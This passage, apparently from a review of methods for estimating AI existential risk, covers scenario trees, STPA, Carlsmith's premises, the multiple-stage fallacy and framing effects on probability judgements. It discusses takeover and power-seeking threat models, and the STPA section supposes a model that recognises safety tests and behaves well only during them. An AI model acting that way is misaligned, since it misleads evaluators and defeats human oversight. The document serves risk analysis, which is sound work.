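Another drawback is that the outcomes are no longer mutually exclusive and may not cover every case. Extreme Moloch can occur with or without misaligned AI, so the same world could suffer both ruinous competition and a slow-rolling catastrophe. The graph also seems to have no place for a small group that ends civilisation with an AI-designed pathogen but never comes close to dominating the world. The project's team admits that the logic of its failure modes is more binary than it should be, and that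 it leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds with both aligned and misaligned systems.

Feedback is also hard to represent in a graph. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop. An analyst can get around this by copying each variable for every year, so that racing in 2027 leads to skipped tests in 2027, which lead to more racing in 2028. But ten variables over ten years become 100, each with its own probability table. The analyst could instead simulate companies and governments as agents that react to one another, but would have to invent rules for how they react.

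An analyst who only wants to understand the feedback loops can leave out the numbers. Koessler and Schuett recommend *causal mapping* to companies whose other methods neglect interactions, and they cite a map by Losi that traces feedback loops in AI regulation. In causal mapping, a group draws the causes and consequences of various risks and joins them with arrows. The map can show that two apparently separate problems sustain each other, but it can't show how likely anything is.

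### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Barrett and Baum's tree and the first of the project's failure modes both depend on some agent gaining the power to overrule everyone else. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this conventional picture the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She contrasts it with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

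Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. None of this is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyber-attack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people can't coordinate a response because they no longer believe any source of information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

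A tree branch that records only whether the cyber-attack occurs would not show how erosion raises the risk of collapse. Suppose such an attack has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. In a healthy society, one attack in a thousand leads to permanent collapse, so the annual risk of collapse is 0.01%. After years of erosion, one attack in ten does, and the annual risk is 1%. The risk is a hundred times higher, although attacks are no more frequent.

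Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This supports the claim that damage can spread quickly, but it is harder to show that the damage would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Connections can also help with recovery, since a country whose grid has failed can import equipment from one whose grid still works. Her example shows that a route to permanent collapse is coherent but isn't evidence that the route is likely, and she says herself that the hypothesis needs testing with simulations.

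Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe an even less noticeable route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests, and voting and consumer choice might not compensate. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn money without workers can use it to influence laws, and the new laws may speed up the replacement of workers.

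In this argument, no AI system has to plot against anyone, and society doesn't have to collapse. The economy could grow every year until people have no practical way to change its direction. Its weakest assumption is probably that people would fail to react as they lost influence, since voters and governments would have years to notice. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any company or country that held back would lose ground to its competitors. The strength of this reply depends on whether the competitors can agree on limits, which nobody knows yet.

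### A root that keeps the slow paths

A tree with a takeover at its root excludes most of these cases from the start, but a tree whose root describes the condition humanity ends up in, however it got there, includes them.

| Path | Root: "AI systems seize control" | Root: "humanity has permanently lost its prospects" |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence overpowers everyone within a week | Included | Included |
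| A cyber-attack tips a weakened society into permanent collapse | Excluded | Included |
| People gradually hand over the economy and the state and can't take them back | Disputed, since nobody seizes anything | Included if the resulting loss is permanent |

Under the second root, the analyst can first ask whether AI systems seized control within a single year. If they didn't, she can ask whether civilisation collapsed. The leaf with two "no" answers includes gradual disempowerment and other cases, such as a permanent human dictatorship.

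Some definitions of existential catastrophe would still exclude gradual ones. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and the point where humanity failed. This may be partly a dispute about words, since even a slow decline could have a last moment when people might still have reversed it. But people might not notice that moment, so an analyst who searches for dramatic events will overlook it. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe would have to change that assumption before using their tree.

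A final state is harder to check than an event. Everyone would know if robots had surrounded parliament, but people could argue for years about whether humans had lost control of the economy. The analyst therefore needs a test, such as whether people could, within ten years, replace the AI systems that run essential services if nearly everyone agreed to. Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI contains a similar test, and the tree that starts with the environment needs one too.

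A tree with a fixed time horizon can also misclassify slow catastrophes. If the tree covers 30 years and a slow decline takes 50, the decline counts as "no catastrophe" even if it was unstoppable by year 25. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* addresses this by defining its outcomes as points of no return, states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely. This catches slow processes earlier, but it makes the definition depend on a forecast, so two analysts who agree about the state of the world in year 30 could still disagree about whether the outcome has occurred.

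### The systems-engineering objection

Some safety engineers object to tracing an accident through a chain of failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents in complex systems often happen when every part works as specified. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software registered the jolt as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. A fault tree that listed only broken components would have missed this sequence.

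Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, so the diagram ordinarily includes loops. Next, they look for instructions that would be dangerous if they were missing, wrong, badly timed or in force for too long. Finally, they ask why a controller might cause one of these problems.

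A safety team might approve AI models on the basis of test results. If a new model recognises the tests and behaves well during them, the team could approve a dangerous system. The tests would have run correctly and the team would have followed its rules, but the feedback it received would have been misleading. An STPA analyst would look for misleading feedback of this kind, and might recommend that the team also monitor the model after release. A good fault-tree analyst could add "the model recognises the tests" as a basic event, but she would have to think of it without the prompt to examine feedback that STPA provides.

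*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA, which is based on the STAMP theory of accidents, to advanced AI. It notes that researchers use "loss of control" for different things, from a misaligned superintelligence breaking out of a laboratory to a very gradual disempowerment of humanity. This ambiguity matters for STPA as much as for a scenario tree, because the analysis starts with the loss to be prevented. An analyst who defines that loss as "an AI escapes" will model the controls around a laboratory and leave out parliaments and labour markets. STPA also produces no probabilities, so a funder can't use it to judge which loss is more likely.

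The usual reply is that trees still work for bounded failures, where the analyst can list the parts and knows how each can fail. The refusal, the filter and the stolen weights in the pathogen example come fairly close to meeting this condition. Jackson and colleagues accept the point for engineered systems with well-understood components, but not for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide its errors. They cite work by Touzet and colleagues that reviews fault trees, event trees, STPA and Bayesian networks, and proposes using firm guarantees against events that society considers categorically unacceptable and probabilities for everything else. The proposal is appealing, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will never seek power.

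Jackson and colleagues report that experts at a 2026 workshop did not agree on which type of diagram suits which risk. One current proposal breaks a cyber-attack into steps and estimates each, while another uses a Bayesian network to judge whether the overall risk has crossed a threshold. Many participants doubted that more detail would help while data are so poor, since a complicated model can look accurate even when it depends on guesses. Attackers and defenders also keep adapting to each other, so a model of one typical attack may soon be out of date.

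There was more agreement that the field needs several models. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first, and Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement can matter more for decisions than accurate totals. This advice is sensible provided the models differ in what they include. A fault tree and a Bayesian network that both start from an attack would both omit gradual disempowerment. The workshop paper concentrates on misuse involving cyber-attacks and biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and on some forms of loss of control, so its conclusions apply mostly where someone can name the event to prevent.

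## Putting probabilities on the branches

Each leaf of an exhaustive, non-overlapping tree needs two numbers: the probability that the future falls in that leaf, and the probability of the root outcome E if it does. Multiplying the two for each leaf and adding up the results gives the total:

P(E) = Σ P(branch) × P(E | branch)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is a theorem, so anyone who dislikes the answer has to change a number or a branch.

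### The five leaves of the doom map

The map of the doom debate by Herrington and colleagues has four questions and five leaves. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that AI makes a catastrophe more likely. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that most of the danger comes from a single AI. If so, she gives an 80% chance that this AI has an internal model and, if it has one, a 50% chance that it expects the danger. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the first column below. All the numbers are invented.

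| Leaf | Probability of the leaf | Probability of catastrophe in that leaf | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not AI-driven | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Several AIs | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| No internal model | 6% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Danger not expected | 12% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Danger expected | 12% | 40% | 4.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.3% |

The first column has to add up to 100%, but the second doesn't because each of its figures applies to a different set of futures. The total is a weighted average of the second column, so you can check the arithmetic by confirming that it lies between 2% and 40%.

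### What 50% everywhere means

The map has a button that resets every value to 50%. The total is then also 50%, because any weighted average of 50% values is 50%. Setting every value to 50% in other structures gives very different totals.

| Structure | What each 50% refers to | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive tree | Catastrophe, given that leaf | 50% |
| Six premises that must all hold | One premise, given the earlier ones | 0.5⁶ = 1.6% |
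| Six independent routes, each sufficient alone | One route leading to catastrophe | 1 − 0.5⁶ = 98.4% |

"50%, because I have no idea" is not a neutral answer. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about the survival stories of Cappelen and his co-authors, where catastrophe requires every layer of protection to fail. He argues that indifference implies a higher risk than it first seems to, because of how the layers relate to one another. In a simple version of the problem with four layers, a 50% chance of each failing gives a risk of 6.25%. But there are also five possible endings (one for each layer that might save us, and one where none does), and treating those as equally likely gives 20%. Someone with no opinion has no obvious reason to prefer either figure. People's judgements also shift with the way a tree is drawn, which is a separate, psychological problem.

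### Carlsmith's six premises

The second row of that table describes a well-known estimate of AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that people will lose control of AI systems, causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. It focuses on what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would affect those plans.

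| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
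| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He thought the fifth step was far from inevitable, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, is far less severe than losing control of the world. But he also thought that a world where the first four premises had come true would be in serious trouble.

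Carlsmith's six premises form a tree with seven leaves. The last leaf, where all the premises hold, has a probability of 5.1%. The other six hold nearly 95% of the probability, and catastrophes can happen there too. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that break one of his premises, but he leaves out other kinds, such as people misusing AI. If the average risk from all causes in the other six leaves were 5%, the total would be nearly 10%, almost double his figure.

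In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising the first premise to 100% would bring the product to only 7.9%, so he had presumably raised his probability for at least one of the other premises.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate anything this way. His main example, retold in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* on the Alignment Forum, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplied to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets put his chance of winning at 75%, while Silver's numbers for the last two stages implied 25%.

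One nomination can't show that 2% was too low in August. The clearer mistake is using 50% for the later stages, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than people thought. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then about 50%, as Silver estimated. But his chance of passing all six is 6.1%, nearly four times the result of multiplying six 50% chances, and after he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 59%.

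Yudkowsky also says forecasters forget that some stages are optional, because there may be other ways to reach the outcome. He adds that they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely.

Kaufman (2016), a blogger, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky called his estimate of his chances with cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". He answered that his probabilities were conditional, that he knew of only one serious route to revival, and that he hadn't been looking for reasons to say no, since he wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprises in a row. But he pointed out that people routinely predict how many prospects will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works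 better than guessing the total. This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but Carlsmith could not measure his probabilities the way a business can measure its rates.

Nate Soares applied the objection to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably unsure about each step will tend towards 1 in 64 (1.6%) with six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, so Soares suspected that the format had produced it.

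Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a shorter version that has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. If the number of steps had been lowering the result, the shorter version should have come out higher. But the check is weak, because he already knew the first answer and deliberately kept his numbers consistent with it.

For the three-premise version, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. So the extra steps lowered the answer even for someone who was watching for the effect, though these were quick guesses by one person. The eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, so the format explains only a little of their disagreement, which is mostly about AI. On three premises, Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's.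 The first premise accounts for a factor of 1.3, the difficulty of alignment for 2.7, and the step from misaligned systems to catastrophe for 4.8.

In his published replies to the comments, Carlsmith says that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" which a good breakdown should match. For example, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after winning the lottery, requires several unlikely events. Multiplying their probabilities is correct, and a shorter list of premises would hide how much has to happen. If one underlying factor links the steps, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise. In the Trump example, the premise might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

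So multiplication is sound when the outcome requires every step and each number assumes the earlier steps have happened. Silver's stages met the first condition but not the second. Carlsmith's premises come close to meeting the first, since he doubts that the exceptions make up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Whether they meet the second is harder to judge. The arrival of APS systems by 2070 probably has little to do with how hard alignment is, so treating those premises as nearly unrelated introduces little error. But premises 4 and 5 both depend on how well society responds. A society that had let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage would have shown that it responds badly, so 40% for premise 5 looks low unless the forecaster has taken that into account. An analyst can check this by first splitting the tree on society's competence, then estimating the later premises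 separately in each branch.

### When ruin has many routes

Soares (2022), by contrast, argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that any one of several failures is enough to cause ruin. He puts the chance of ruin from AGI at over 90% within our lifetimes. To survive, he argues, humanity has to find a way of deploying AGI that prevents global destruction, solve the technical alignment problem, and have organisations that handle the system safely. He accepts that these conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent people turn out to be. That makes survival likelier than multiplying separate probabilities would suggest.

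In his comments on Carlsmith, he illustrated the idea with three conditions for surviving until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he said were not his own, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. For example, a modest research community could solve an easy problem.

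If all six of Carlsmith's premises hold, there is a catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the risk. Soares's three conditions are supposed to be necessary for survival. The product of their probabilities, 22.5%, is a maximum for the chance of survival only if humanity does need all three. If humanity would certainly survive with all three in place, and had a 30% chance otherwise, its chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%.

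*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slight overestimates for many mutually exclusive routes to disaster add up to a large one. Ten routes at 3% each come to 30%, but a forecaster who puts each at 6% because she is reluctant to go lower will get 60%. Few people do this sum explicitly. More often they call the case for doom "disjunctive" and leave each route's probability vague, which makes the error harder to find.

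### Ranges, sensitivity and cruxes

A single overall probability does not show how uncertain its author is. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. Using his low-end figures for every premise gives about 1%, and using his high-end figures gives about 40%.

Setting every probability to the low end of its range, or every one to the high end, gives the widest possible range of results. The doom map offers this as its worst-case mode but generally recommends another, which draws each probability independently from within its range and shows the spread of results. High and low draws then partly cancel. With six premises, each between 40% and 60%, the extremes of the product are 0.4% and 4.7%, while about nine in ten random results fall between 0.9% and 2.4%. The narrower range is justified only if errors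 in one premise are unrelated to errors in the others, since a forecaster who is too gloomy about every premise should expect a result near an extreme.

*Sensitivity analysis* shows which value affects the total most. The map calculates how much the total changes for a small change in each value. In the invented example above, raising the risk in the "Not AI-driven" leaf by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to the total, because that leaf has 40% of the probability. The same change in "Danger expected" adds only 0.12 points. When probabilities are multiplied together, adding a point to the lowest one raises the total most. Adding ten points to one of Carlsmith's 40% premises would raise his total from 5.1% to 6.4%, while adding them to his 80% premise would raise it to 5.8%.

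The map also has a *crux analysis*, which compares two people's trees and shows how one person's total would change if they adopted the other's value at a single node. In the map's example, raising A's risk for worlds with several AIs from 10% to 15% raises A's total by 2.2 points, while lowering B's from 15% to 10% lowers B's total by 2.4 points. The effects differ because A and B give that branch different weights, apparently about 44% for A and 48% for B.

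Agreement on one node can move people further apart. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both give a 60% chance to the AI-driven branch.

| | Risk if AI-driven | Risk if not AI-driven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 30% | 1% | 18.4% |
| Optimist | 5% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Pessimist, after accepting the optimist's 4% | 30% | 4% | 19.6% |

The gap grows from 13.8 points to 15 because the pessimist had been the more hopeful of the two about nuclear war and asteroids, which had hidden part of their disagreement about AI. The two now agree about more than they did before, but anyone who judges a debate by whether the final numbers converge would count this one as a failure.

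People can make such comparisons only if they use the same tree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown and filling in your own probabilities, on the grounds that it is much easier to correct a flawed model than to build a new one.

Some critics think these numbers shouldn't reach policymakers at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* doesn't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but questions whether any estimate cited in policy debates is justified well enough to support burdensome restrictions, for example on open models. Lohn (2026) is less critical in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

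### "Dissolving" the risk

Bates, who posts as Froolow, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for an AI essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. He took Carlsmith's premises and gave each a range of other people's estimates instead of a single number. A computer then drew a value for each premise at random, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

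A small example shows how the method can give such low figures. If the right probability for each of two premises is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, but three of the four are below 10%. Bates concludes from patterns like this that averages are misleading. His 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together and taking the appropriate root. In the example, this method gives 12.5%, half the ordinary average.

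The critics mainly object to that choice of average. In the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another answered that it is a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, though with exceptions. The objection seems right, because if all four cases are equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is 25% by the same formula that applies to the leaves of a tree. An insurer who charged a 12.5% premium for many such risks would go bankrupt. One extremely dangerous world can keep the total probability high even when most of the others are fairly safe.

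A range of opinions is also different from a range of ways the world could turn out. If one forecaster gives both premises 90% and another gives both 10%, their probabilities multiply to 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Drawing each premise's probability independently mixes the forecasters and produces two cases of 9%, which neither forecaster believes. The method also assumes that Carlsmith's six premises are the right structure, so it leaves out whatever he left out.

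Bates's advice to funders still holds despite these objections. If the risk is either very high or very low, it is worth spending a lot to find out which.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of choosing the questions for a *conditional tree*, which they define as a simple network of events that would each make an ultimate outcome more or less likely. The outcome they used was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

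Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Each gave a probability for the outcome, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle later. For example, the answer to the "administrative disempowerment" question is yes if, by 2030, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or do one of several comparable things.

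Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. From this the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*, which is roughly how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate of extinction risk. Of the measure's several mathematical versions, the simplest to illustrate is the average size of the change. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance. One event has a 10% chance of happening, and would move her to 11% if it did and to 1% if it didn't. The expected change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 points. Another event would move her to 50%, but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Its expected change is about 0.1 points, so asking about it is far less useful.

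McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview-based questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The ratio was eleven for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but that result was not statistically significant.

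| Question | Share of uncertainty about extinction it would resolve |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Best of the popular questions (success at "superalignment", aligning superhuman AI) | 0.28% |

Answering even the best question would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty, so these forecasters didn't expect any single event to resolve it. They cared most about concrete harms, while the experts put more weight on whether alignment had succeeded and on advanced capabilities.

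The comparison was easy to win, because a question's popularity on a forecasting site doesn't depend on how much it reveals about human extinction. There were also only eight forecasters, and they spent at most a minute on each estimate. The scores record how much the forecasters expect to change their minds, but they may not actually do so. The first real check will be in 2030, when questions start to resolve. Several of the best questions are now in Metaculus' public series *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast extinction both if each event happens and if it doesn't.

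### Why a typology's probabilities don't add up

The indicators in a conditional tree can all happen, as can the types in a typology, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) examines eleven claims that someone who rejects AI doom might rely on and gives nine of them probabilities, such as 15% for AGI not arriving by 2040 and 30% for intelligence leading to moral goodness. (He has since raised his P(doom) to about 17%.) The nine probabilities add up to 218%. This is fine because several of the claims can be true together and he never adds them.

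He does add probabilities within one claim, that AI won't try to conquer the universe. He gives 2% to AGI having no goals of its own, 40% to its being aligned by default, and 8% to its being "misaligned but non-expansionary", for a total of 50%. He can add these because he means the three cases to be mutually exclusive. The word "misaligned" keeps the third from overlapping with the second.

Suppose an analyst using the four-type list of takeover, engineered pandemic, managed transition and plateau gives takeover 10%, an engineered pandemic 8%, and both together 3%. The probability of at least one is then 10 + 8 − 3, or 15%. Someone who saw only the first two figures could conclude only that it lies between 10% and 18%, since the pandemics might all occur in takeover worlds or none might. In Kaufman's example, a person who puts 50% on war, 50% on war with Russia and 50% on war with China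 contradicts himself, unless he thinks any war would be against both.

Scaling the figures so that they add up to 100% makes matters worse. Suppose the managed transition gets 50% and the plateau 40%, so the four types total 108%. Dividing each by 1.08 cuts the probability of takeover from 10% to 9.3% merely because some of the types overlap. It also leaves no probability for a war over AGI or anything else the list omits.

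Scaling shares to total 100% can mislead even outside forecasting. McCaslin and colleagues sorted their questions into four subject categories, putting some questions in more than one. They state that they scaled the shares to 100% for easier comparison, which gave AI acceleration 36%. The four category counts add up to 123, but the project produced 75 questions. If those 75 are the questions they sorted, 44 of them, or 59%, were about acceleration.

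## How the layout changes what people judge likely

The probabilities calculated from a scenario tree depend on people's estimates, and those estimates change with how the tree is drawn. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s and found that people judge a cause more likely when it has its own branch, and more likely still when it has two, than when it is grouped under "everything else". None of their experiments concerned AI, so it is a matter of judgement how far the results apply to researchers estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

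### The car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed college students and garage mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Groups saw different versions, with four to eight main branches. One version had seven: a weak battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and divided them among the branches. Some groups saw a pruned tree that lacked three of the named branches.

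Removing branches from a tree doesn't change how often cars break down or why. The removed causes now belong under "all other problems", so that branch should grow by exactly the number of cases the missing branches would have received. Among the mechanics, it grew by only about half that number, and among the students by even less. The invented figures in this table show how a shortfall of half affects the rest of the tree.

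| Cases out of 100 | Full tree | Pruned tree, consistent answer | Pruned tree, half the cases moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three branches that pruning removes | 40 | no branch | no branch |
| Three branches that remain | 54 | 54 | 74 |
| All other problems | 6 | 46 | 26 |

People assign the 20 missing cases to the remaining branches, which they now judge more than a third likelier than before. Leaving war out of a tree of AI risks would therefore make the residual branch too small and make takeover and engineered pandemics look too likely.

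In the same study, the number of branches apparently mattered more than how much detail they contained. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, made little difference. But when the researchers presented one branch as two, people assigned more cases to the pair than the single branch had received.

All of these comparisons are between groups of people, so they show that the judgements were inconsistent but not which tree produced the better ones. The fuller tree isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since giving a rare cause its own branch might just as easily lead people to overestimate its likelihood.

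### Three explanations for the small residual branch

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the shortfall. One is *availability*, the tendency to judge something unlikely because it doesn't come to mind. A person who sees no branch for the fuel system may simply not think of an empty tank. Another is *ambiguity*. A corroded cable could count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so if the starting branch is missing, people may put the cable under "battery" instead of "all other problems". The third is *credibility*. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and so reasonably infer that the residual branch is small. To isolate the effect of availability, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the tree was and separately recorded which causes people could think of.

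The three explanations call for different remedies. If availability explains the effect, the analyst should get forecasters to think of more causes before they give any numbers. If ambiguity does, the analyst should define terms more precisely, and if credibility does, the analyst should warn plainly that the tree is incomplete. All three problems could easily affect AI trees. "Creators" in Critch and Russell's tree has two reasonable readings, and a tree by well-known researchers probably looks more complete than it is.

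### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually judge the second to be likelier. The theory assumes that each description has some amount of *support*, s, which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the support:

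P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* a description, which means naming its parts, generally increases its support. Suppose "an AI catastrophe within 30 years" has a support of 10 and "no AI catastrophe" has 90, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. Unpacking either description can change that probability without any new information about AI. If an analyst names three kinds of catastrophe, with supports of 8 for a takeover, 5 for an engineered pandemic and 5 for a war over AGI, the total support for catastrophe rises to 18 and its judged probability to 18/108, or about 17%. If she instead unpacks "no AI catastrophe" into a plateau with a support of 60 and a managed transition with 70, the judged probability of catastrophe falls to 10/140, or about 7%.

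This is awkward for both sides of the debate about AI catastrophe. Soares unpacks catastrophe by listing many separate routes to it, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne unpack survival by describing several ways humanity might live through the arrival of powerful AI. Both lists may contain good arguments, but each would probably raise a reader's estimate of the outcome it unpacks even if its arguments were bad.

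The theory also predicts when people's probability judgements will fail to add up to 100%. With two possibilities, the shares of support always total 100%, and Tversky and Koehler found that people's judgements of two complementary events do too, but judgements of three or more possibilities usually don't. For example, suppose three mutually exclusive outcomes each have a support of 40. A person judging one of them merges the other two into "anything else", which might have a support of 50 instead of 80. Each outcome then gets 40/90, or 44%, and the three together get 133%.

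Tversky and Koehler found that this excess is larger when people estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies, so asking "in how many of 100 such worlds?" should reduce it a little. It would not remove the excess, because the mechanics in the car experiment showed it even though they were counting cases out of 100.

### The pull towards equal shares

Availability can't fully explain the effect, because the wording of a question can change people's answers even when they haven't forgotten any of the possibilities. Asking for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will be and that it won't. Asking for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven. With no forecast, a person who treats the possibilities as equally likely would answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second,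 although the questions are equivalent.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this effect *partition dependence*. They think people typically start by giving every branch equal probability (the *ignorance prior*) and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the effect for both separate events and continuous quantities. They argue that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully explain it.

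The effect on continuous quantities matters when asking people when AGI will arrive. Someone who splits probability equally among the options 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and "later" gives an 80% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. If the options are "by the end of 2030", "2031 to 2050" and "later", an equal split gives a 33% chance of arrival by that date.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes such judgements as a weighted mixture of the support for an event and a belief that all branches are equally likely. In a simple version, where w is the weight on what the person really believes:

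judged probability = w × belief + (1 − w) × (branches for the event ÷ all branches)

If a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and w is 0.7, her answer depends on which tree she is given.

| Branches offered | Equal share for takeover | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover; no takeover | 1/2 | 22% |
| Takeover; another AI catastrophe; no AI catastrophe | 1/3 | 17% |
| Takeover; another AI catastrophe; plateau; managed transition; anything else | 1/5 | 13% |
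| Sudden takeover; gradual takeover by one system; gradual takeover by many systems; another AI catastrophe; no AI catastrophe | 3/5 | 25% |

The same belief produces answers from 13% to 25%, depending on the tree. The last two trees both have five branches and differ only in whether the analyst divided the safe futures or the takeovers. An analyst who is worried about takeover will naturally divide it more finely, which will raise her forecasters' estimates of takeover and make them seem to share her worry.

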